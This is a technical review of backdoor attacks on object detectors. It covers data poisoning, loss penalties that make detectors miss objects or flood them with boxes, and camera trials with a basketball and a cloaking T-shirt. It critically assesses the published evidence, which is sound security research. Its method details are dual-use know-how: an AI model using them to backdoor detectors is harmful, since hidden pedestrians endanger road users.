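Deleting labels works less well for a rare class. When Chan and colleagues tried to hide sheep instead of people, they edited only 1% of the images and hid a much smaller share of the sheep than they had of the people. They attribute this to the detector having too few examples to learn from.

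Overlapping objects are another difficulty. Suppose a pedestrian with the trigger stands in front of a car. The attacker deletes the pedestrian's label, but part of the trigger also lies inside the car's box, which is still labeled. The detector is then trained to ignore one object with the trigger and report another. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) addresses this by poisoning a chosen box and all the boxes that overlap it.

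### Boxes with no width or height

Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, extended the attack to objects of any class. Their trigger was a white patch in the middle of the object, a tenth of the width and height of the object's box. An annotation normally lists the box's centre, width and height, and the object's class. The researchers set the width and height to zero and left the rest unchanged.

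A box without area has an IoU of 0 with every candidate. A detector that matches candidates to labels by overlap therefore finds no match for the object, and training treats its region as background. But the annotation still contains a position and a class. A detector such as DETR, which pairs predictions with objects by total error, could learn from it to output a tiny box of the correct class.

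Dunnett and colleagues found unwanted boxes when they examined this attack. Some objects got duplicate detections, and "phantom" boxes appeared close to others. They suspect that the zero-size labels caused these errors, and one result supports this explanation. Faster R-CNN lost almost half its normal accuracy under the original attack, but almost none when they removed the zero-size boxes completely. The attack hid slightly fewer objects without those boxes, so including them had greatly reduced accuracy while making the attack only slightly more effective.

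Luo and colleagues consider their attack hard to notice because annotators often forget a box, especially in crowded images. That is plausible if a person only glances at a few pictures, but a program that checks for zero-width boxes would find every altered label in seconds. Deleting the boxes is therefore also stealthier.

### Leaving every label correct

Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, disagree that missing labels are easy to overlook. They argue that an inspector can compare the number of objects in an image with the number labeled in its annotation file. Their attack alters only the images, so the two numbers still match.

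Attackers scatter copies of the trigger, a small square of coloured noise, over the background of training images, with five copies per image in the main tests. The copies never touch an object's box or one another. For each predicted box that is not responsible for an object, the original YOLO loss adds 0.5 × (C − 0)², where C is the predicted confidence and zero is the correct value. A background box with a confidence of 0.30 adds 0.045 to the loss, which training reduces by pushing the confidence toward zero. After many such examples, the detector treats the noise square as a sign of background.

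At test time, the attacker puts the square on an object. No training image had the square on an object, but the detector's association between the square and background is strong enough to outweigh the object's own features. In YOLO, the confidence of the object's boxes drops. In Faster R-CNN, the region proposal network stops proposing the object's region, so the second stage never processes it. Cheng and colleagues plotted these scores across images and found that they dropped as expected.

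A square trigger that covered an object would hide it anyway, so the researchers attacked only objects at least five times the trigger's width and height. They also counted only objects that the same detector had found without the trigger. These precautions make their evidence for a learned association fairly convincing.

The attack has drawbacks for the attacker, however. Cheng and colleagues altered 10% of the images for the two YOLO detectors but 100% for Faster R-CNN and DETR, so anyone who inspected the images for the latter two, instead of the annotations, would find noise squares in every one. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to the object instead of keeping the size used in training, the success rate fell by 19 to 24 percentage points. Training with squares of random sizes removed the difference.

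### A penalty on the correct class

These methods change the training data, so they influence the detector only indirectly, and each depends on how the victim's loss treats the altered examples. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues instead assume that the attacker controls training, and they add a penalty to the loss. The penalty applies to every predicted box whose IoU with a trigger-bearing object exceeds a set threshold, and it grows with the box's score for the object's true class.

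For each such box, the penalty is −log(1 − σ(z − τ)). Here z is the raw score of the true class, which can be any number, and σ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. The constant τ sets the score above which the penalty becomes strong. When τ is zero, the penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. It is 3.00 when p is 0.95, 0.69 when p is 0.50 and 0.05 when p is 0.05.

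Training also pushes a box's raw score down less strongly as the score falls. The strength of the push is σ(z − τ), which equals the box's probability when τ is zero, so a box with a probability of 0.95 is pushed 19 times as strongly as one with a probability of 0.05. Training therefore acts mainly on boxes that would still reveal the object and has little effect on those already suppressed.

This is the same function as the class term in SPONGE, apart from the constants. In *BadDet+*, the attacker needs lower confidence, which is further evidence that the published SPONGE formula contains an error.

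The penalty has to cover all overlapping boxes because of NMS. In the street frame, boxes 4 and 5 on the pedestrian scored 0.88 and 0.57, and NMS deleted box 5 only because box 4 ranked higher. If an attack lowered box 4 to 0.10 and left box 5 alone, the threshold would remove box 4, box 5 would survive, and the detector would still report the pedestrian.

Objects without the trigger incur no penalty. Dunnett and colleagues also argue mathematically that the attack preserves normal detection. They divide the features of a triggered object into an ordinary part and a part that comes from the trigger, and show that the penalty changes the classifier only along the trigger part, so clean images are unaffected to a first approximation.

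The proof assumes that the final classification layer is linear, that the loss is convex and that the two parts are uncorrelated. Dunnett and colleagues offer it as intuition, not a guarantee, because real training also changes the earlier layers. On COCO, the attack lowered DINO's clean accuracy from 50.4 to 44.4 mAP, a larger drop than the first approximation of zero. The other two detectors lost only about 1 point.

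### "Background" as the wrong class

Dunnett and colleagues treat disappearance as misclassification into "background", a view that applies to all three detector designs. Faster R-CNN has an explicit background class, and DETR has "no object". YOLO has neither, but a box with low scores for all classes amounts to the same thing. Hiding a stop sign and making it look like a person both require the detector to stop recognizing the sign, and the two attacks differ only in what replaces the "stop sign" label.

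Suppose a detector gives a box on a car probabilities that add up to 1: 0.90 for "car", 0.06 for background and 0.04 for "truck". Lowering the raw score for "car" by 4 makes each of the other probabilities e⁴, or about 55, times as large relative to that of "car". The probabilities become 0.14 for "car", 0.52 for background and 0.34 for "truck".

The detector no longer reports a car, but with a threshold of 0.25 it now reports a truck, so suppressing the true class is not enough to hide an object. The result also depends on the label. If the attacker has deleted the label, the normal loss treats the region as background and pushes the "truck" score down too. If the attacker has relabelled the car as a truck, the normal loss pushes that score up. The same penalty therefore works for both attacks.

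BLINDING spreads the probability over all classes so that none reaches the threshold. It therefore doesn't require a replacement class, and "background" doesn't have to be the most probable class.

Treating disappearance as misclassification also helps explain why it is harder to plant through data alone. A detector with 8,400 candidates per image might have a dozen on the triggered pedestrian. If the attacker deletes the pedestrian's label, those twelve become background examples, and the thousands of ordinary ones easily drown out their effect on training. A wrong label such as "truck" keeps them among the few examples of real objects, where each has more influence. The penalty avoids this problem because it is a separate term whose weight the attacker chooses.

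Dunnett and colleagues set that weight to 1 for most detectors but 0.001 for YOLOv5. They think YOLOv5 is more sensitive to it because its normal loss already penalizes wrong classes strongly, which makes a large extra penalty mostly redundant.

### One object or the whole scene

The attacks need different kinds of access and have different effects at the scene:

| Method | What the attacker changes | Where the trigger must be | What the detector misses |
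|---|---|---|---|
| BLINDING | the loss and some images | anywhere in view | objects of every class across the image |
| Deleted labels | some images and labels | on the object | the object, if it belongs to the chosen class |
| Zero-size boxes | some images and labels | on the object | the object, whatever its class |
| Triggers in the background | some or all images | on the object | the object, whatever its class |
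| BadDet+ penalty | the loss, some images and labels | on the object | the object, whatever its class |

BLINDING and the *BadDet+* penalty both require control of training, while the other three methods need only altered data. An attacker who can only alter data might still manage global blindness. Chan and colleagues made a single trigger relabel all the objects in an image, using poisoned data alone. An attacker could similarly delete all the labels in images that contain the trigger. A busy street with no labels would look more suspicious than one missing box, and some training programs skip images that have no labels, which would defeat the attack. There is no evidence yet on how well the method would work.

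BLINDING gives the attacker more freedom at the scene than local disappearance, which needs a separate trigger for each object. Hiding five pedestrians would take five triggers. Local disappearance suits people who want to hide themselves and can wear the trigger, for example on a T-shirt. With BLINDING, one ball at the kerb can hide pedestrians without their knowledge.

The ball can affect the detection of a distant car only if information about it reaches the part of the network that scores the car. In a convolutional detector such as YOLOv5, each prediction depends on a patch of the image around it. The patch is large in a deep network, but its edges usually have less influence than its centre. A transformer such as DETR can relate any part of the image to any other. In some detectors, blindness might therefore weaken with distance from the trigger, but Zhang and colleagues don't break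 down their results by distance.

Even in a transformer, a backdoor may work mainly near the position where the trigger appeared in training. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained DETR to label every object "person" when it saw a trigger, which was always in the top left corner. When they moved the trigger to 144 positions across the image, the average success rate was only about 4%, whatever the trigger's size. Within an 80-by-80-pixel area around the original corner, the rate ranged from 13% for a 10-pixel trigger to 51% for a 50-pixel one.

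They addressed this by varying the trigger during training, photographing a mug from several angles and inserting it at different sizes and places. The experiment with the fixed corner concerned wrong labels, but the same problem probably applies to missed objects, since in both cases one trigger has to affect objects elsewhere in the image.

Liu and colleagues list *Detector Collapse* among the attacks that don't work from arbitrary positions. This seems to conflict with tests in which Zhang and colleagues placed one trigger at random in each test image and still measured a large drop in accuracy. Random placement fairly tests the average effect, but it could hide positions where the trigger works poorly.

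Local disappearance is harder to spot in the detector's output than global blindness. If the pedestrian in the street frame wears the trigger, the list of detections still contains the car and even the false pedestrian at the litter bin, so it looks normal unless somebody compares it with the picture. Global blindness empties the list, and a program can easily notice a drop from a dozen objects to none between two frames. On a quiet road at night, however, an empty list is normal, so one that omits a single pedestrian may not stand out.

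### Blindness compared with overload

Overload fills the screen with boxes and can delay the detector by a second or more, but blindness does neither. Fewer candidates pass the threshold, so NMS has less to do. In the street frame, all ten candidates would fall below 0.25, and NMS would make no comparisons. Zhang and colleagues timed only SPONGE, but nothing in the BLINDING loss would make the detector slower. A monitor that checks for missed deadlines would therefore detect overload but not blindness.

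The two failures also have opposite effects on the rest of the system. A car that receives hundreds of false obstacles may brake for no reason, which is dangerous in traffic but at least draws attention. Software that relies on the camera alone treats an empty list as a clear road. A tracker can fill a gap of a few frames by storing where objects were, but it will eventually drop them if the trigger stays in view. Radar or lidar could still detect the pedestrian, as long as the software doesn't discard their readings because the camera found nothing.

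## Experiments on benchmark images

To measure how much accuracy a detector loses under SPONGE and BLINDING, Zhang and colleagues pasted a trigger into ordinary photographs. They attacked the small version of YOLOv5 and a Faster R-CNN, each on COCO and on VOC. The default trigger was the chessboard, scaled to an eighth of the image's width and height and placed at one random spot in each test image. It was half-transparent, so each pixel under it was the average of the photograph and the chessboard.

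### Accuracy with and without the trigger

The table gives mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector, dataset | Clean images: no backdoor | Clean images: SPONGE | Clean images: BLINDING | Triggered images: no backdoor | Triggered images: SPONGE | Triggered images: BLINDING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 37.4 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 49.8 | 47.9 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
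| YOLOv5, COCO | 35.3 | 34.5 | 34.1 | 32.6 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 52.7 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 50.3 | 3.6 | 13.5 |

On clean images, the backdoors lower accuracy by 0.8 to 2.6 points. A buyer without a clean version of the same detector to compare it with would have little reason to be suspicious. On triggered images, SPONGE removes nearly all of the accuracy, and BLINDING leaves between a fifth and just over a quarter of the clean detector's accuracy on the same images. The chessboard trigger lowers the clean detector's accuracy by only a few points, so the backdoor training causes nearly all of the drop.

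These effects are large, but the paper overstates them. Its introduction claims a deterioration of about 99.9% for Faster R-CNN on VOC. In the results, SPONGE reduced mAP there from 46.6 to 0.6, a drop of 98.7%, and BLINDING reduced it to 11.1, a drop of 76%. The drops also stay below 99% when measured from the accuracy on clean images or at the other published IoU thresholds.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the mAP under BLINDING that the detector misses most objects. This is plausible, but badly placed boxes seem to cause some of the drop. When the required IoU rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the clean Faster R-CNN loses a third of its mAP on triggered COCO images (from 53.8 to 35.7), while the one backdoored with BLINDING loses 60% (from 14.2 to 5.7). The other three combinations of detector and dataset show the same pattern, which suggests that the remaining boxes fit their objects less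 well. At an IoU of 0.5, YOLOv5 on VOC still reaches an mAP of 28.4 under BLINDING, compared with 77.2 without a backdoor.

The near-zero mAP under SPONGE is hard to interpret for a different reason. False boxes that score below the correct ones hardly lower mAP, as the litter bin in the street frame showed. mAP approaches zero only if false boxes score above the correct ones or the correct ones are missing. SPONGE could shrink correct boxes until they no longer count as correct. If the 200-by-100-pixel box on the car shrinks to 20 by 10 inside the car's outline, its IoU with the annotated box is 200/20,000 = 0.01. The evaluation then counts a false positive and a missed car, even though the box is on the car. Zhang and colleagues published no count of false boxes, so the longer processing time is better evidence of a flood than the low mAP.

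They also varied the settings one at a time, using YOLOv5 on COCO. A larger trigger made the attacks stronger, while the share of poisoned images and the trigger's transparency made little difference. The chessboard, a cartoon cat, a flat picture of a basketball and random noise worked about equally well as trigger patterns. They reported no error bars or repeated runs, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

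### Comparison with earlier attacks

Zhang and colleagues trained earlier attacks on the same detectors and datasets. The next table gives mAP on triggered images, where a lower number means more damage. For the first group, Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack that uses zero-size boxes so that it created many false boxes of random classes around the trigger.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | YOLOv5, VOC |
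|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adding or relabelling objects** | | | | |
| Generate an object | 17.0 | 32.5 | 18.5 | 35.4 |
| Misclassify one region | 25.8 | 36.0 | 19.7 | 37.5 |
| Misclassify all objects | 14.4 | 28.3 | 14.2 | 20.8 |
| Zero-size boxes, adapted | 11.7 | 18.5 | 15.2 | 26.7 |
| Correct labels | 29.8 | 41.9 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| SPONGE | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| **Hiding objects** | | | | |
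| Zero-size boxes | 16.6 | 17.4 | 22.6 | 33.0 |
| Correct labels | 29.3 | 40.0 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| BLINDING | 6.6 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 13.5 |

According to the abstract, the improvement over the best existing attacks is about 10 to 60 percentage points. The gap over the strongest rival in each group is 6 to 20 points. It reaches 60 only against weaker rivals, and only when measured by mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

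Even the smaller gap is weak evidence of which attack is better, because most of the rivals had a different aim. If a photograph shows ten objects and the trigger is placed at random, an attack that hides the object carrying the trigger can hide one or two of them at best, and none if the trigger lands on the road. The detector's mAP stays high because the attack is local. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these attacks work only when the victim object is close to the trigger. Only one rival, which misclassifies all objects, was originally designed to affect the whole image.

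SPONGE and BLINDING also had the advantage of changing the training loss, while the rival attacks changed only the data. No experiment tests the two advantages separately, for example by using data poisoning alone to try to cause global blindness in the same detectors.

The comparison also may not reproduce the rival attacks faithfully. Chan and colleagues' original object-generation attack added a false "person" box. Extra "person" boxes can lower the average precision of only one class out of 80, which can lower the mean by at most 1.25 points. Yet with Faster R-CNN on COCO, this attack's mAP is 16 points below the clean detector's on triggered images. The version in the comparison must have damaged many other classes too, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how.

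### Why mAP is a poor measure of missing objects

An attack can sharply lower mAP even when the detector still finds every object. Suppose a set of images contains ten cars, and the detector puts a correct box with a score of 0.6 on each. If an attack adds four badly placed "car" boxes near each car, all scoring 0.9, the ten correct boxes remain but rank below the 40 false ones. Precision is then at most 10/50 = 0.2 at any level of recall, and average precision for cars drops from 1 to 0.2.

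Dunnett and colleagues found this kind of discrepancy when they re-tested earlier disappearance attacks on COCO. As the trigger, they placed a blue square in the centre of an object, with sides a tenth as long as the object's shorter side but always between 4 and 24 pixels. They made a separate test image for each object, in which only that object had the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these objects for which the detector no longer outputs a box of the true class with an IoU of at least 0.5.

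The table shows this rate, with mAP on clean images in brackets. FCOS is a one-stage detector.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – (39.2) | – (37.0) | – (50.4) |
| Zero-size boxes | 28.7% (37.6) | 44.4% (20.4) | 97.9% (41.6) |
| Deleted boxes | 35.1% (37.3) | 39.7% (36.6) | 97.4% (38.0) |
| Triggers in the background | 33.4% (35.3) | 38.2% (35.7) | 32.2% (44.1) |
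| Triggers in the background, random sizes | 55.2% (35.5) | 61.9% (35.1) | 79.9% (38.5) |
| BadDet+ | 97.0% (38.0) | 98.5% (36.1) | 97.6% (44.4) |

The attack with zero-size boxes made 98% of the objects disappear on DINO but only 29% on FCOS. The mAP on triggered images was low for all three detectors, at 4.9 on FCOS, 3.8 on Faster R-CNN and 0.2 on DINO, so mAP alone would wrongly suggest that FCOS missed nearly all the objects.

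The two measurements also differ in the number of triggers, a difference Dunnett and colleagues don't discuss. The original mAP test put a trigger on every object in the image, while the ASR test used one trigger at a time. Several triggers together may hide more objects than one does, so duplicates and misplaced boxes may not explain the whole gap. Counting missed objects in the images with many triggers would distinguish between the two explanations.

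The only evidence for BLINDING on benchmark images is mAP. On Faster R-CNN with COCO, BLINDING left an mAP of 6.6. The attack with zero-size boxes left a lower mAP, 3.8, on the same type of detector, yet more than half the objects were still detected when tested one by one. An mAP of 6.6 therefore can't establish how many objects a driver-assistance system would miss. The comparison doesn't show that BLINDING fails, because the tests used different triggers and placements.

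### Success rates that ignore duplicates

Counting objects can also mislead if the count covers only the error that the attacker wanted. The relabelling attack on Faster R-CNN often left a correct label beside the wrong one, and the same happened on other detectors. The share of objects that kept a correct detection, which Dunnett and colleagues call the true detection rate, was 75.9% on FCOS, 58.3% on DINO and 44.7% on Faster R-CNN. With the BadDet+ penalty, the rates fell to between 1.5% and 3.2%.

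They attribute the differences between detectors to how each one pairs boxes with objects during training. DINO assigns one prediction to each object, so a wrong label fully affects that prediction. FCOS and Faster R-CNN assign several, and one of them may keep the original class. Their results on photographs of traffic signs fit this explanation. With triggers in fixed positions, Faster R-CNN kept the correct class on 86% of signs and DINO on 6%. But on COCO, DINO kept more correct labels than Faster R-CNN, so the explanation is incomplete.

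What counts as a success also varies from paper to paper. In *DETOUR*, Liu and colleagues define success separately for each type of attack:

- For misclassification, one wrongly labelled object in the image is enough, even if the detector labels nine others correctly.
- For generating objects of any class, one box that matches no real object is enough. The false pedestrian at the litter bin would count as a success, with no trigger and no backdoor.
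- For global disappearance, the detector must miss every object in the image.

An 85% rate for misclassification may therefore indicate a weaker attack than the same rate for global disappearance. Liu and colleagues also report no rates for a clean detector, so ordinary false positives may make the attack that generates objects look more successful than it is.

### Moving and resizing the trigger

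A trigger trained in one corner works poorly elsewhere, whether the attacker wants the detector to miss objects or to mislabel them. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues compared a fixed patch with the mug, whose position, size and angle varied during training. They tested both triggers on six attack goals and again averaged the success rates over 144 positions. All the results below are for DETR and a trigger 50 pixels wide in a 640-pixel image.

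| Goal | Fixed patch, trained corner | Fixed patch, all positions | Varied mug, same corner | Varied mug, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel all objects as "person" | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Give each object another wrong class | 84.8% | 7.3% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Generate objects of one class | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Generate objects of any class | 100% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 96.9% |
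| Hide all objects of one class | 99.6% | 9.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Hide all objects | 96.7% | 16.2% | 97.7% | 90.6% |

Varying the trigger's position during training hardly changes its success rate in the top left corner, but makes it work almost everywhere else. This is probably because a detector that always sees the trigger in that corner during training can learn to recognize the pattern only there. When the position varies, only the pattern predicts the wrong output.

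The comparison changes the trigger, its position, its size and the viewing angle at once, so it can't separate their effects. A smaller experiment suggests position matters a great deal. Training with the same patch at two places instead of one raised the average over the image from 5.9% to between 17% and 47%, depending on the places chosen. The trigger still worked mainly near the places used in training.

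The attack's success also depends on the patch's size. A patch that DETR had learned at 50 pixels succeeded 87% of the time at that size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. Shrinking the patch lowers the success rate more than enlarging it does, probably because the network reduces the image's resolution in its early layers and loses small details. The varied mug's average success over all positions and goals also fell, from 91% at 50 pixels to 87% at 70.

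For local disappearance, the position of the trigger on the object can make a similar difference. When Dunnett and colleagues tested YOLOv5, deleting boxes from the training data hid 65% of traffic signs with the trigger at a fixed place on the sign and 17% with it at a random place. With BadDet+, the rates were 93% and 87%. The colour of the BadDet+ trigger mattered less. Green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares all hid more signs than the original blue one.

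These findings may explain why Zhang and colleagues measured a large drop with randomly placed triggers. The team doesn't say where it put the triggers in the training images. If the positions varied, as in the mug experiment, the detectors could have learned to respond to the trigger regardless of its position.

The main results in *DETOUR* probably come from VOC, a smaller and easier dataset than COCO, so they may not hold for COCO. Liu and colleagues say that they used COCO, with about 118,000 training images, for the main experiments. But they report 76 seconds of training per epoch (one pass through the training images), which would require processing about 1,550 images per second on a desktop graphics card. The results also use class names from VOC, such as "aeroplane" and "motorbike".

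### Tests by other groups

Wang and colleagues, who work at a different university from Zhang and colleagues, came closest to an independent replication. To test a defence, they implemented SPONGE and BLINDING themselves and produced 72 backdoored detectors with each attack. The detectors covered YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on COCO and VOC, and varied in the trigger's pattern, size and position and in the poisoning rate.

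However, they kept only the successful models, those that scored above 60 mAP on clean images and below 5 on triggered ones, both at an IoU of 0.5. They don't say how many models they discarded. Their work therefore shows that another group can produce both attacks, but not how reliably the attacks work.

It also doesn't confirm the original numbers. Zhang and colleagues published results for eight backdoored models, and only one of them, SPONGE on Faster R-CNN with VOC, would have passed this filter. All four BLINDING models would have failed, because they scored between 14.2 and 28.4 on triggered images. Wang and colleagues must have used a stronger version of BLINDING, or settings that suited it better, such as larger triggers. No other group appears to have published a replication that includes the failures.

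Liu and colleagues also aimed to hide all objects, as BLINDING does, but they did it by deleting every label in the triggered images and training with DETR's normal loss. The mug made every object disappear in 91% of cases on average across the image. (The paper uses different abbreviations in its definitions and its results, so the match between this attack and its result is inferred by elimination.) An attacker can therefore cause blindness without a special loss, at least on DETR.

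This is still not a test of data poisoning alone, because Liu and colleagues also controlled the training. They chose new triggers, sizes and positions in each epoch, which someone who only publishes a dataset can't do. For the disappearance attack, they also poisoned 70% of the images, which would be hard to hide in a published dataset.

The nearest evidence for overload comes from event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. In *Event Burst Trigger*, Baek, Lee and Lee (2026) attacked SpikeYOLO, a detector for these cameras. They inserted bursts of artificial events into 10% of the training samples and added many overlapping false boxes to the labels, without changing the loss. The trigger then made NMS take up to 38 times as long.

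Baek and colleagues designed the false boxes to overlap so that NMS would delete most of them, while SPONGE shrinks its boxes so that they survive. The final list of detections therefore stays close to normal, and they report that mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell by less than 9.9 points. That could still be a noticeable loss, but it is far smaller than the collapse under SPONGE. A detector can be severely overloaded while its mAP stays fairly high, so a test for overload has to count candidate boxes or measure processing time.

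### What pasted triggers can show

Pasting a trigger into photographs lets researchers test thousands of scenes, compare each with the same scene without the trigger, and change one setting at a time. Clean and backdoored detectors give very different results on the same images, which is good evidence that the backdoored networks learned to respond to the trigger.

These tests also give the attacker nearly ideal conditions. The same program inserts the trigger in training and testing, so the detector often receives almost exactly the pattern it learned. When a camera captures a physical trigger, lighting, blur, viewing angle and compression change that pattern. The half-transparent chessboard has no direct physical equivalent, since a printed square or a ball hides whatever is behind it. Although Liu and colleagues describe *DETOUR* as a practical attack, they too pasted the photographs of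 the mug into the test images instead of putting the mug in front of a camera.

The size of a pasted trigger can also imply an unrealistic distance. A basketball is about 24 centimetres wide, so it would have to be about 1.7 metres from a camera with a 60-degree field of view to fill an eighth of the image's width. A mug 8 centimetres wide would have to be about 0.9 metres away to fill 50 pixels of a 640-pixel-wide image. At 10 metres, the ball would be about 13 pixels wide in the same image, much smaller than the default trigger in either set of tests.

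## Camera trials with real objects as triggers

An attacker who leaves a ball at the kerb as a trigger has very little control over its size, position and clarity in the camera image, which researchers can choose when they paste a trigger into a photograph. The backdoor works only if the network still recognizes the ball.

### How a trigger looks to a camera

The farther a trigger is from the camera, the smaller it appears. A camera with a 70-degree field of view captures a strip about 1.4 times as wide as its distance from the scene (2 × tan 35°). At 5 metres the strip is 7 metres wide, so a 24-centimetre basketball takes up 0.24/7 of it, or 22 pixels of an image 640 pixels wide. The table gives the width in pixels for the ball and for two larger objects that researchers have used as triggers.

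| Object | 1 m | 5 m | 10 m | 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, 24 cm | 110 | 22 | 11 | 4 |
| Front of a T-shirt, 50 cm | 229 | 46 | 23 | 8 |
| Umbrella, 1 m | 457 | 91 | 46 | 15 |

The default pasted trigger in *Detector Collapse* would be 80 pixels wide here, and the ball appears that wide only at about 1.4 metres. At 30 metres, the ball is half as wide as a cell in YOLOv5's finest grid. An object at that distance would need to be 1.44 metres wide to look as large as the ball does at 5 metres. A higher-resolution camera doesn't solve this, because the detector first shrinks each picture to its own input size.

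The viewing angle matters most for flat triggers. A print turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears half as wide, and at 75 degrees it appears about a quarter as wide. A ball has the same outline from every side. A T-shirt bends and folds with the body, and an arm or a bag can hide the pattern on it.

Lighting changes a pattern's colours and contrast, and strong sun can wash it out completely. Printing adds more errors, because printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show and glossy paper reflects light.

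Movement blurs the picture. If a car passes the ball at 10 metres per second from 5 metres away, an exposure of a hundredth of a second produces a 9-pixel smear on a ball that is 22 pixels wide.

The attacker can't choose where in the image the trigger appears, at least when the camera moves. In the *DETOUR* tests, the change in position alone stopped most triggers from working if the detector had learned them in one fixed corner.

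### The basketball trial

Zhang and colleagues tested their backdoors with a real camera and a YOLOv5 model trained on COCO. As triggers, they used printed versions of their four patterns and a real basketball. They filmed 100 consecutive frames at each of five distances from 1 to 5 metres and each of five angles from 15 to 165 degrees. Their triggering success rate (TSR) is the share of frames in which the attack worked.

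The detector learned each printed pattern in one fixed form. To train it on the real ball, the researchers instead used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add basketballs to clean photographs, with a picture of a ball as the reference. Each inserted ball looked slightly different, and nobody had to photograph a ball in thousands of places.

The table gives the TSR in per cent. For the printed triggers it shows the lowest and highest of the four patterns.

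| What varied | Trigger | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | printed | 52–61 | 72–90 | 3–40 | 0–5 | 0 | 27–38 |
| Distance | real ball | 53.7 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 86.7 | 40.5 | 75.0 |
| Angle | printed | 5–17 | 18–67 | 88–95 | 17–66 | 6–15 | 27–52 |
| Angle | real ball | 58.5 | 85.0 | 91.5 | 86.3 | 60.0 | 76.3 |

Every printed trigger fails completely at the farthest position, while the real ball still works in 40.5% of frames. The printed triggers also lose most of their effect at steep angles, as expected from the geometry. But the ball loses about a third of its effect there even though its outline doesn't change, so something else must cause that loss, perhaps the light, the background or the ball's place in the image.

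The triggers were not more reliable at very close range. At the nearest position, each of the five worked in only about half to three fifths of the frames. They may have appeared larger than the detector had learned to recognize.

Zhang and colleagues changed the training and the object at the same time, so their comparison doesn't show that real objects make better triggers than prints. The varied training could easily account for most of the improvement. They could have separated the two effects by showing a printed basketball to the detector trained on varied balls.

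A more basic problem is that the paper doesn't say whether this trial tested overload or blindness, or what counted as a success in a frame. A 98% success rate means little if one false box was enough, but it is alarming if every object in view had to vanish. The paper also reports no rate for a clean detector on the same scenes, so ordinary errors could make up part of the result.

The published rates include 14.68% and 58.45%, even though a share of 100 frames has to be a whole percentage. The team may have averaged several recordings, but the paper doesn't mention this.

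Consecutive frames are also nearly identical. At 30 frames per second, 100 frames last just over three seconds, so each position is closer to one observation than to a hundred. The trial used only one natural object and one detector. It shows that the effect can still occur with a real camera at a few metres, but it doesn't provide a reliable success rate for other objects or places.

### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

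The largest body of camera evidence concerns local disappearance. *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. The aim was to make the detector miss whoever wore the shirt and still find everyone else. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) reports on the same 19 videos, about 11,800 frames in all, so the two papers amount to one experiment.

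To make the poisoned data, the researchers filmed three volunteers in shirts of different colours. They drew boxes around everyone except the person in the blue shirt. They correctly labelled people in black or yellow shirts with the same bear, which taught the detector that the bear alone was not the trigger. They added 502 of these images to the VOC training data, about 3% of the total, and later added 50 more taken in poor light or at long distances.

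They then used a phone to film other people wearing the shirt, indoors and outdoors. A frame counted as a success if no box overlapped the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5. The table gives the average success rate in per cent for 16 of the videos. The attack used only data poisoning on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet (another one-stage detector), but on Faster R-CNN it also changed the training.

| Scene | Videos | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN |
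|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 3 | 1–2 m | 90.5 | 94.7 | 100 | 89.2 |
| Corridor | 1 | up to 5 m | 98.1 | 100 | 91.4 | 98.7 |
| Camera circling the wearer | 1 | up to 1 m | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 97.4 |
| Open ground | 5 | up to 7 m | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Car park entrance | 3 | up to 8 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Busy sports court | 3 | 1–10 m | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 88.5 |

In two further videos from a crowded indoor space, where bystanders didn't know about the experiment, the attack succeeded in every frame on all four detectors. The shirt had much higher success rates than the basketball, and worked over longer distances. It is about twice as wide as the ball, which should roughly double its range. It also had to hide only one person, whose body surrounds the trigger.

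The training photographs probably helped even more. They showed the actual shirt on moving people, so the detector had already learned it with folds, shadows and blur. The 50 extra images raised the average success rate on YOLOv3 from 86% to 98%, and from 58% to 100% in one video of the sports court. An attacker can therefore make up for a weakness at long range with a few suitable photographs.

The attack works less well across viewing angles than the reported success rates suggest. The researchers list one video as covering views from behind the wearer round to the front, with success rates between 97.4% and 100%. But they also say that the detectors correctly found the wearer when the bear was out of sight. If both statements are true, the rates must leave out the frames in which the bear was hidden. In a video that showed the wearer only from behind, the detector missed the person in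 just 5 of 661 frames. The researchers excluded this video from the averages because the trigger wasn't visible.

That exclusion matters to someone hoping to walk past a camera unseen, because the shirt hides its wearer from a camera in front but not from one behind.

The IoU rule also counts some partial detections as disappearances. If a box covers only the upper 45% of a person, its IoU is 0.45 and the frame counts as a successful attack, although a car's software could still react to the box. Ma and colleagues do not report how often clean detectors miss the same people. Neither problem is likely to overturn the main result, because the attack's success rates are near 100%, but both make the small differences between detectors hard to interpret.

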